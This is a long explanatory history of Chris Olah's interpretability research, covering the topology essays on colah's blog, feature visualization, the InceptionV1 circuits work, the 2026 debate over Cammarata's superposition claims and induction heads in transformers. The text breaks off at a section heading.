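# From colah's blog to mechanistic interpretability at OpenAI and Anthropic

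## What the blog's essays of 2014 and 2015 argued

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2014 and 2015 he published illustrated essays on his personal site, colah's blog, about what happens inside neural networks, the learned programs behind modern AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah*, he grew up in Toronto, left a mathematics degree there after about a year, won a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship in 2012 (a grant for young people who pursue something other than college), and went on to Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the Google years from 2015, but Olah was already an intern with Google's deep-learning group in 2014, and two of the essays came out of that internship. Olah now describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that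 people can understand, which the field calls mechanistic interpretability. In 2014 he sought the same understanding mainly through pictures and topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which properties of a shape survive stretching.

### Neurons, layers and representations

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into another, such as a score for each digit the picture might show. It works in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, also called units, which all do the same calculation. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a further number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation.

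Olah's running example of an activation function was tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The sigmoid has the same shape but runs from 0 to 1. ReLU, a third common choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A tanh layer computes tanh(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table (or matrix) of weights and b is the list of biases. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over many examples, in whatever direction reduces the error.

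If a layer has two neurons, its output is two numbers, so each input can be plotted as a point on a plane. Three neurons need three dimensions, and a hundred neurons need a hundred, which nobody can draw. A layer's representation of the data is the set of these points in that layer's space. The last stage of a classifier divides the final representation with a straight line (a plane in three dimensions, a "hyperplane" in more) and assigns one class to each side. The earlier layers therefore have to rearrange the data until a straight cut can separate the classes. Data that can be separated this way is called linearly separable.

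### Stretching without tearing

Olah posted *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* on 6 April 2014. He began with tiny networks, because with two or three neurons per layer one can draw every representation and see everything the network does. His first dataset was two curves on a plane that no straight line can separate. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) separates them by moving the data so that a straight boundary in the hidden layer corresponds to a curved one in the input. Olah animated this movement. He also showed a network with four hidden layers unwinding two slightly entangled spirals, and another network failing on a more tightly entangled pair.

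The animations show space deforming like a rubber sheet, and Olah proved that a tanh layer does this when it has as many outputs as inputs and its weight matrix W is invertible (its determinant is not zero). Multiplying by W rotates, scales and shears the space, and multiplying by the inverse of W undoes this. Adding b shifts every point by the same amount, which subtracting b reverses. Applying tanh to each coordinate squeezes the infinite plane into a square, but tanh is always increasing, so different inputs give different outputs and the step can be reversed. All three steps are continuous in both directions, which makes each one a homeomorphism, and a chain of homeomorphisms of any length is also a homeomorphism. Such a map can greatly distort distances, but it cannot tear a connected shape in two or move something from the inside of a closed loop to the outside.

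Olah claimed that, because of that last restriction, no network of any depth can classify one simple dataset unless some layer has at least three units. In this dataset, class A is a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin, and class B is the surrounding ring between radius 2/3 and radius 1.

If every weight matrix is invertible, the ring still encloses the disc in the final representation, however misshapen both have become. Any straight line with the whole ring on one side has the disc on that side too, so no line can separate them. If some matrix has determinant zero, that layer flattens the plane onto a line, and points that lie along one particular direction land on top of each other. Any line through the disc also crosses the ring, so some points of the disc land on points of the ring, and no later layer can tell them apart. When Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units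 on this data, it got stuck at 80% accuracy. A third unit made the problem trivial, because the disc can then move out of the ring's plane and another plane can pass between them.

He used an even smaller case, with data on a line, to show what the extra unit contributes. A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and B is the two outer intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A layer with one unit can stretch or flip the line, but A stays in the middle, so no single cut separates A from all of B. With two units, the first can learn to output roughly 1 when x > −1/2, and the second when x > 1/2.

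| Points | First unit | Second unit | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, left part | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| A | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B, right part | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for A and 0 for both parts of B, so the straight line where this difference equals 1/2 separates the classes. In a real network the units switch on gradually, so the line of data becomes a smooth curve that bends past these three corners.

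### What the proof leaves out

The 2014 proof works only if each step can be reversed, and Olah noted mid-proof that ReLU cannot be reversed. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so the original number cannot be recovered. The proof therefore does not cover ReLU networks.

The conclusion still holds for ReLU networks in which each layer feeds only the next. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) showed this by replacing the flat half of ReLU with a curve that rises very slightly, which makes the function invertible and changes the network's output as little as one likes. He proved that if no hidden layer is wider than the input, the network's decision boundary can never be a closed loop and always extends to infinity. He then tried a disc-and-ring dataset in an online demonstration tool. With six layers of two units each, the boundary narrowed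 to a neck around the disc but could not close. A single layer of three units easily closed it into a rounded triangle formed by three lines.

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, extended the result to every continuous activation function that only rises or only falls. They also found that it does not hold for residual networks, or ResNets. These add each block's input back to its output through a "skip connection", which allows a ReLU block to compute x + 2·ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x. (For x = −3 it gives −3 + 6 = 3.) Taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the plane along both axes, which turns the disc into a quarter-disc in a corner and the ring into a quarter-ring around it. The two coordinates of a point now add up to less than 0.48 in the disc and more than 0.66 in the ring, so a ResNet with only two units per layer can separate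 the two with a straight line.

Olah's claim about "a neural network" is too strong without qualification. Skip connections, which are now standard, permit folding, and so do some popular activation functions that dip before they rise. Olah acknowledged the other big limitation, which is that these tasks are hard only because the networks are so narrow.

### The manifold hypothesis

Olah argued that the toy examples of discs and rings are relevant to real images if the manifold hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that natural data lies on lower-dimensional curved surfaces ("manifolds") within the space of all possible inputs. For example, if you slide an object across a photograph or slowly change the lighting, the picture traces a continuous curve through the space of images. Olah also cited work by Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues, who found that small patches of photographs form a Klein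 bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. If the hypothesis is right, he argued, classifying images fundamentally means separating tangled manifolds.

Olah thought it unlikely that the manifold of dog pictures sits entirely inside the manifold of cat pictures. He found linked shapes more plausible, such as two interlocked rings in three dimensions, which layers of three units cannot separate but which come free in a fourth dimension. He still doubted that real data contains such links, and thought higher-dimensional versions of them were more likely.

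Ren and Lim, who cite the essay as an early form of the untangling intuition, tested both halves of this. On two interlocked rings, networks with plain ReLU layers of three units never exceeded 92.8% accuracy, while ResNets of the same width reached 100% in their best run at every depth from three to eight layers. They then projected images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to three dimensions and consistently detected links in 27 of the 45 pairs of classes. On deer and dogs, a linked pair, activation functions that can fold beat those that cannot by 1.2 percentage points. On frogs and ships, an unlinked pair, the difference was 0.1. These results only weakly support the essay's larger hope, because a link in a three-dimensional projection need not exist among the original images, which have 3,072 dimensions, and Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational.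 An effect of about one point also suggests that tangles of this kind are a small part of what makes image classification hard.

Olah recognized that a network can stretch the tangled part of the data very thin and misclassify only the few points caught in it, which gives good accuracy without solving the topological problem. His intuition was that this is a dead end. He connected it with adversarial examples, images changed imperceptibly in a way that makes a network misclassify them, because tiny changes to the input have large effects in a badly stretched region.

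Olah also proposed remedies. One was a new type of layer that would move points along a learned vector field. Another was to classify each point by its nearest neighbors instead of requiring a straight cut between classes. On handwritten digits, replacing the last layer of a trained network with a nearest-neighbor rule lowered the error from 1% by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Networks trained for that rule from the start did worse, with errors of 4 to 5%. Olah wrote that he still liked the approach on aesthetic grounds. He presented the essay as research in progress, done in the open, and thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, among others, for comments. The topological program did not go much further, and Olah later wrote that it had given him little traction.

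### Drawing what nobody can see

Useful networks have far more neurons per layer than the two or three that are easy to draw. *Visualizing MNIST*, from 9 October 2014, is about dimensionality reduction, the set of tools for getting from thousands of dimensions down to two or three. Olah tried them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A point picked at random from that space looks like static, which means that the digits fill only a tiny part of it. Olah was more cautious about the shape of that part than he had been in April. He mentioned both the manifold hypothesis and a rival idea, that such data forms blobs with tentacles, and wrote that nobody really knows.

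The simplest tool is principal components analysis (PCA), which shows the cloud of points from the angle that spreads them out most. On MNIST, this puts the ones on one side and the zeros on the other, but the remaining digits overlap badly because any flat view of a curved structure makes parts of it overlap.

Multidimensional scaling aims to preserve the distances between points rather than find a good viewing angle. Write d* for the distance between two digits in the original space and d for their distance in the drawing. The method moves the points around to minimize the sum of (d* − d)² over all pairs, as if a spring of the right length connected every pair. The sum cannot reach zero because two dimensions cannot reproduce all the original distances. Those distances are also not very informative. In Olah's example, two similar digits were 4.53 apart and two very different ones were 12.0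 apart, less than three times as far.

This is a reason to care only about which points are close together. One can connect each digit to its three nearest neighbors and let the connections pull while all other points repel. In Olah's drawing of that graph, a six sat among the zeros, and its connections showed that it belonged there because it was badly written and looked like a zero. t-SNE, the method he relied on most afterwards, works similarly but lets points be neighbors to varying degrees. It separated the digits into clusters, and within the cluster of ones it lined them up by slant, from leaning forward to leaning slightly back, without being given any labels for slant. It also made mistakes. In one run, the zeros ended up in two groups because some sixes got stuck in between.

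Each method preserves one property by giving up others, and Olah insisted that the methods complement each other. In a t-SNE plot, the axes have no meaning and only the closeness of points matters.

### Looking inside trained networks

*Visualizing Representations*, from 16 January 2015, applies these tools to the hidden layers of networks. Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of a hundred neurons on MNIST and drew the digits twice, once from the raw pixels and once from the hidden layer. The classes are tangled in the first drawing and much better separated in the second. The same thing happened to the two curves on the plane, but this network is too large to draw directly. Olah said that other people had made such plots before him, and that his contribution was to take the idea seriously and see how far it went.

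The most ambitious example was a translation model that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues published in 2014. One half of the model reads an English sentence word by word and packs it into a single vector (a list of numbers), and the other half writes the French sentence from that vector. When Olah plotted the vectors of many sentences with t-SNE, they were grouped mainly by first word, not by meaning as he had presumably expected. The second word produced smaller groups within these, but only in some places.

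He suggested two possible reasons. When he read off the vector, the model was about to produce the first French word, so the first English word may have mattered most at that moment. Or the first word may be the hardest to translate, since for every later word the model can use what it has already written. The essay doesn't choose between these explanations. A plot like this can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't establish which explanation is right, because it shows only how the vectors are arranged, not what the second half of the model does with them.

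Word embeddings are vectors of a few hundred numbers, one for each word, which form when a network learns a language task. Words with related meanings lie close together, so a t-SNE plot of the vectors has regions for food, cities and parts of the body. Directions also carry meaning. The vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" is about the same as "queen" minus "king". Olah used such differences as directions for gender and age, and looked for the words furthest along them in vectors that Stanford researchers had trained on Wikipedia. "Boss", "tactical" and "midfielder" came out as masculine, and "pregnancy", "nurse" and "actress" as feminine. He stressed that this reflects how people use language, that another body of text would give different results, and that the technique might be useful to sociologists. In a footnote, he called it a very bold claim that such a space captures meaning,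 but defended it by noting that several different models seemed to do so.

### Comparing whole networks

Training the same network twice produces two different representations, but much of the difference is trivial. Neuron 3 in one network may do the job of neuron 7 in the other, or one cloud of points may be a rotated copy of the other. Olah wanted to ignore such differences, so he described each representation only by the distances between its points. For a fixed set of digits, one measures the distance between every pair at a given layer and records the results in a square table, the distance matrix. Rotating or reflecting the cloud or reordering the neurons doesn't change these distances, so representations that differ only in these ways have the same matrix.

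The next step is to treat each matrix as one long vector, so that a whole representation becomes a single point, and to run t-SNE on a collection of these points. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named the procedure meta-SNE. On the resulting map, two representations lie close together if the same digits are similar in both. Olah imagined tracking a network's position on this map during training, and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) if the network moved toward runs where that rate was known to be too high. The map could also show whether two equally accurate models work similarly inside. The drawback is that it doesn't show what individual neurons do, because the method deliberately discards that information.

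To explain the purpose of looking inside networks, the essay also compares a network to a telescope, through which one learns something about the instrument but more about the stars. Olah thought that understanding a model requires understanding the data it works on, and he used this to answer the complaint that researchers should stick to simpler, more understandable models. He argued that people do not understand how they recognize objects by sight, and that they would if an understandable model could do it, so no model that anyone really understands can. He added that he did not mean this as a proof but was "pretty serious" about it. The inference is shaky, because people can understand a model's mechanics without understanding what it has learned, which is roughly the case with neural networks.

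### Representations as types

Olah's September 2015 essay *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming* still used the idea of representations, but not the geometry. In it, he guessed that decades later, once the field had matured, people would see deep learning as a kind of programming.

The comparison starts from types. In a programming language, a type specifies the form of a piece of data, such as a whole number or a string of text, and one function can pass its result to another only if the types match. Similarly, a layer that has learned to process one representation can't usefully process another, even if both are lists of a hundred numbers. Programmers declare types in advance, but neighboring layers learn a shared representation during training.

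Functional programming, a style that builds programs by combining functions, also has standard patterns for applying one function many times. A fold goes through a list and keeps a running result. To add up 3, 4 and 5, it starts at 0, adds 3, then adds 4 to get 7, then adds 5 to get 12. A recurrent network that reads a sentence has the same structure. It applies the same layer, with the same weights, to each word in turn and to the vector it has built up so far, and the last vector represents the whole sentence. A network that generates a sentence from a vector follows the reverse pattern, an unfold, so the translation model in the January essay is a fold followed by an unfold. Olah found counterparts for other designs too. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, corresponds to mapping one function over a sliding window.

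In this picture a person writes the rough outline of a program, leaves some of its functions blank, and lets training fill them in from examples. The correspondence is exact for the outline, since a recurrent network of that kind is a fold. It does not cover what the learned functions compute, a subject Olah took up later when he compared trained networks to compiled programs. The essay offered no experiment or theorem. Olah found the idea beautiful but warned his readers that it was speculative and probably wrong.

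## Feature visualization at Google Brain and the Circuits thread at OpenAI, 2015 to 2021

The maps in Olah's early essays show how a layer arranges its inputs but not what any one neuron responds to. At Google, Olah began studying the neurons themselves. In June 2015 he, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka published pictures made with a technique that soon became known as DeepDream. Their program changed a photograph's pixels to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of an image classifier already detected in it, so that animals appeared in clouds, for example.

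Two years later Olah and Shan Carter founded Distill, an online research journal. Its articles followed the form of colah's blog, with long plain-language explanations and interactive diagrams. Most of Olah's work on image classifiers appeared there before the journal paused in 2021.

### Drawing what a neuron detects

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert turned the DeepDream idea into a research tool. They studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. They credited the core idea to Erhan and colleagues, who published it in 2009 using almost no constraints to keep the images looking natural. Most of the research since then had worked on that problem.

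Feature visualization keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input image to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. The program starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the network to get the neuron's activation. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower that activation. The program moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process many times. If a(x) is the activation on image x, each step replaces x with x + η∇a(x), where ∇a(x) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size.

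Other choices of a(x) produce pictures of other parts of the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures by maximizing a neuron's activation at all positions in the image together. Maximizing the squared activations of a whole layer gives DeepDream.

Optimization can, at least in principle, show what a neuron responds to, because it keeps only the changes to an image that raise the neuron's activation. Searching a collection for photographs that strongly activate the neuron is easier, but a photograph of a dog contains ears, fur, grass and perhaps a leash, and the search doesn't show which of these caused the activation.

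In its plain form, the method fails, producing a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly, much like the adversarial examples that had worried Olah in 2014. The three researchers did not fully understand why, but they suspected network operations that skip over positions or pool them together, since these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

One remedy is to jitter the image, shifting it by a random amount before each step, and perhaps to rotate or rescale it too. This removes fine patterns that work only when their pixels line up exactly with the network's grid, but preserves shapes such as eyes and curves. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced jitter in 2015.

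Another remedy changes how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of light to sharp differences between neighboring pixels, and the strengths of these patterns describe the image in the Fourier basis. The program adjusts these strengths instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It also separates the color channels, which are correlated in photographs. The images that activate the neuron most remain the same, but the optimization now tends to end at a different, less noisy one.

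Stronger constraints produce prettier pictures but make them harder to interpret. If a second network that has learned what photographs look like guides the process, the result can be almost photorealistic, but then nobody knows which parts are there because they activate the neuron and which parts the second network supplied.

Even a clean picture shows only one extreme case of what activates a neuron. One neuron's picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures together and penalized similarity between them, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

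They also doubted whether single neurons were the right things to visualize. Random directions in a layer often gave interpretable images, though less often than single neurons. Adding a neuron for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" produced a black-and-white mosaic. They compared this to arithmetic on word vectors, which Olah had used as an example of meaningful directions in January 2015. They did not know how to find the meaningful directions in an image classifier, or whether there were any besides the neurons.

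*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined feature visualizations with attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image or a network contributed to the network's output. For activation atlases (2019), Carter, Olah and colleagues returned to the kind of map used on the blog. They used dimensionality reduction to lay out activations from a million images, and showed feature visualizations instead of dots.

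### Three claims about features and circuits

By then Olah had moved to OpenAI, where he led the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles that examined InceptionV1 piece by piece. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious study. Most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior, but Olah and his colleagues were prepared to spend thousands of hours tracing a network's parts. They made three claims about what researchers find when they do this.

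1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The model for this was three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

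Their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in every nontrivial vision model they had examined closely, but they had not systematically compared networks. If universality is false, whatever one learns about InceptionV1 may be true only of InceptionV1.

### How a network detects a curve

The best evidence for the first two claims came from an early layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b. Some of its neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to the same curve at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle.

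These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The weights between one early curve detector and one later one form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position. When Olah and colleagues drew this grid for two detectors with the same orientation, the large positive weights lay along the path of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of the curve, each in its proper place. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the later neuron. The later neurons' outputs feed into detectors for more complex shapes in the next layer.

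The group offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualization reliably produces curves. The photographs that activate the neurons most contain curves at the expected angle, and photographs with poorer curves activate them less. On artificial drawings, the neurons respond to curves near their angle and only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When a photograph is slowly rotated, one neuron in the family stops firing as the next starts.

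The other three arguments concern the weights. A person can read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights, as described above. The neurons that receive the curve detectors' outputs detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the group set all the circuit's weights by hand, working from their explanation rather than the trained values, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

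I find no equivalent of this last test in the blog's maps.

A t-SNE plot can suggest an explanation, but nobody can rebuild part of a network from it. If the explanation of the weights had left out something essential, a detector built from it would not have worked.

Many smaller weights remain unexplained, the analysis leaves out one ReLU step between the two layers, and Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something else occasionally makes the neurons fire. Even so, the evidence is unusually thorough for a claim about a few neurons in one early layer.

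### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

Deeper layers were harder to interpret. Neuron 55 of layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented it as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They ruled out the possibility that this one responds to something cats and cars have in common, because its feature visualizations contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

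Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

The group's explanation came from a second case, a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The group called this superposition, and presumed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a photograph, so a later layer could in principle use the combination of active neurons to distinguish them. Anthropic later modeled the idea mathematically.

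### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the two people who had found the car circuit, rejected this account. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies why AI models behave as they do. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and Olah misread both cases and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

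*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi 高允毅, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how Cammarata re-examined the two cases. He tuned the visualization of the cat-and-car neuron to stay close to how real photographs activate it, and also looked at what suppresses it most. He found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. The whiskers and fur in the old pictures were a side effect of ImageNet, which has so many cats and dogs that the optimization easily drifts toward them.

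The flames and water jets are the strongest evidence here, because a detector for cats and cars should not respond to either. But a loose enough description can fit almost any set of photographs, so the V-shape interpretation needs the same tests as the curve detectors, most importantly tests on drawn shapes that contain no animal or vehicle.

Cammarata traced gradients in the car circuit and cut connections one at a time. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as cars and dogs often do. The signal then continues into the circuits for cars and for dogs. The superposition account requires a later neuron that recovers the car from the combination, but Cammarata found none. He says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. A single example is weak evidence for a general principle, whichever interpretation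 of it is right.

Cammarata blames the mess in InceptionV1's deep layers on its architecture, and on weak tools that made it look worse. He trained versions with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where the original had almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. The original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so these results are better evidence about the new networks than about the one in *Zoom In*.

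In probably his most direct test of superposition, Gao cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons makes unrelated features share one, that should have happened here. He reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but broader, with one neuron for curves and rings in place of ten separate curve detectors. The choice of an early layer limits the result, because simple shapes occur in nearly every photograph and merge easily into broader ones. A layer that detects rare, unrelated objects would be a harder test.

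Cammarata's own explanation for most remaining polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect others, each related to the one it developed from. In a language model, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

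Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% he could not yet explain. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that such figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, so the two results differ in tools and standards as well as in models.

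### Replies

The essay quickly found enthusiasts, but several researchers objected. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

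Earlier work on InceptionV1 also points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders found curve detectors that were missing from the known family and not visible in single neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into purer parts. According to Gao, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoder features respond more broadly than the original neurons, and Gao suggests that the method may create the features it appears to find. But if it does, it is hard to explain why the new curve detectors fall at just the missing angles.

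Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues followed up with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment, and that short descriptions can capture and predict what they do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the sparsity figures came from one model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised that model's prediction error by 2.9%.

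inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This leaves the 90% figure untouched, since it concerns how many neurons take part and not whether each has one job. It does show how much would remain to explain after every neuron had a label.

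Two other pieces from November 2026 suggest that Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition is not entirely a mistake. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in these neurons because the interference would be too great, but expects something like it in the shared vector that a language model's layers use to pass information to each other.

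### OpenAI after Olah

Olah left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI kept working on interpretability, including the 2023 neuron project and, in 2024, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. In 2026 it explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but judged it weaker than the employee-level access Altman had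 promised.

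## Transformer circuits and superposition at Anthropic, from 2021

At Anthropic, Olah's group turned from image classifiers to the transformer, the design behind Claude and most other current language models. The group published its work in an online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A reader's post from when the series began, *transformer circuits*, quotes the group's statement that the Distill Circuits thread had inspired it to try reverse engineering transformers into programs people can understand.

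### Induction heads

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, keeps one vector for each, and predicts the next token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Attention layers consist of "heads", which move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each token separately.

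The group left out the MLP layers and studied models with at most two attention layers, which made the mathematics manageable. GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and uses both attention and MLPs. Within an attention head, one product of weight matrices, the QK circuit, determines which earlier token the head attends to. Another, the OV circuit, determines how that token changes the prediction. In a one-layer model, researchers can multiply both out into tables whose rows and columns are tokens. These tables show that each head holds patterns of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely to come next".

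Because the head stores the link from A to B separately from the link from A to C, it makes a peculiar kind of mistake. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. The group often found such errors in the weights. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, so even this model is too large for anyone to keep in mind.

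A two-layer model can do something more sophisticated. Suppose a story has mentioned Mr Dursley, whose name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached "D" again.

1. At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends one token back and adds a signal to the vector for "urs", to the effect that "D" came before it.
2. At the new "D", a head in the second layer looks for an earlier token that carries this signal, and finds the first "urs".
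3. That head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, so "urs" becomes the likelier next token. At the following step "ley" becomes likelier in the same way.

The second-layer head is an induction head. It needs no prior knowledge of the name and works even on repeated strings of random tokens. One layer isn't enough, because the search in step 2 depends on what another head did in step 1. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these heads in larger models and found that they form abruptly early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They had causal evidence that the heads produce this ability in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models with MLP layers was mostly correlational.

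Elhage and colleagues called leaving out the MLP layers a major weakness of their work. They had made much less progress with those layers, whose neurons rarely had one clear meaning.

### The network as a compiled program

Olah's informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains why this mattered so much. The essay compares a trained network to a compiled program, which a machine can run but which lacks the variable names that help a human reader. The network's parameters (its weights and biases) are the compiled instructions, its activations are the memory that the instructions act on, and its architecture is the machine that runs them.

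Olah credits the analogy to an earlier article, *Visualizing Weights*, which Voss and colleagues published in the Circuits thread in 2021. *Visualizing Weights* compared weights to binary instructions and neurons to variables, to argue that a weight has no meaning until one knows what the neurons at both ends of it represent.

In the 2015 essay on types, a person writes the outline of a program and training fills in the missing functions. The 2022 essay is about understanding the functions that training produces, and it treats the outline, which was the focus in 2015, as the machine that runs them. In 2015 a representation was a format shared by two layers, which a programmer could rely on without knowing what any number in it stood for, whereas in 2022 it is a block of memory that somebody has to divide into variables before any instruction makes sense. Olah's example is the line "y = x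 + 5", which explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are.

Olah argues for reading the program because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Nobody can check them all, but the parameters are a finite description that covers every one. In a footnote, he considers the objection that one needs to understand the network only on the data manifold, where real inputs lie. He writes that he was once "personally quite invested in this approach". He still thinks the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, but far too many to make the problem easy, since almost any object could enter a given photograph from any side. The 2014 essay on manifolds, which the footnote does not name, used an object sliding across a photograph to argue that images form manifolds. Olah now uses nearly the same example to argue against the approach.

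The argument shows that reverse engineers need separable variables, but not that networks have them. No programmer chose a network's variables to be easy to think about. Olah was hopeful because processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together, and activation functions work on single neurons, which may likewise encourage features to line up with neurons. He used the term "privileged basis" for a set of directions that features are encouraged to line up with. This alignment fails in polysemantic neurons, which he described as a really tricky problem.

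### Five features in two dimensions

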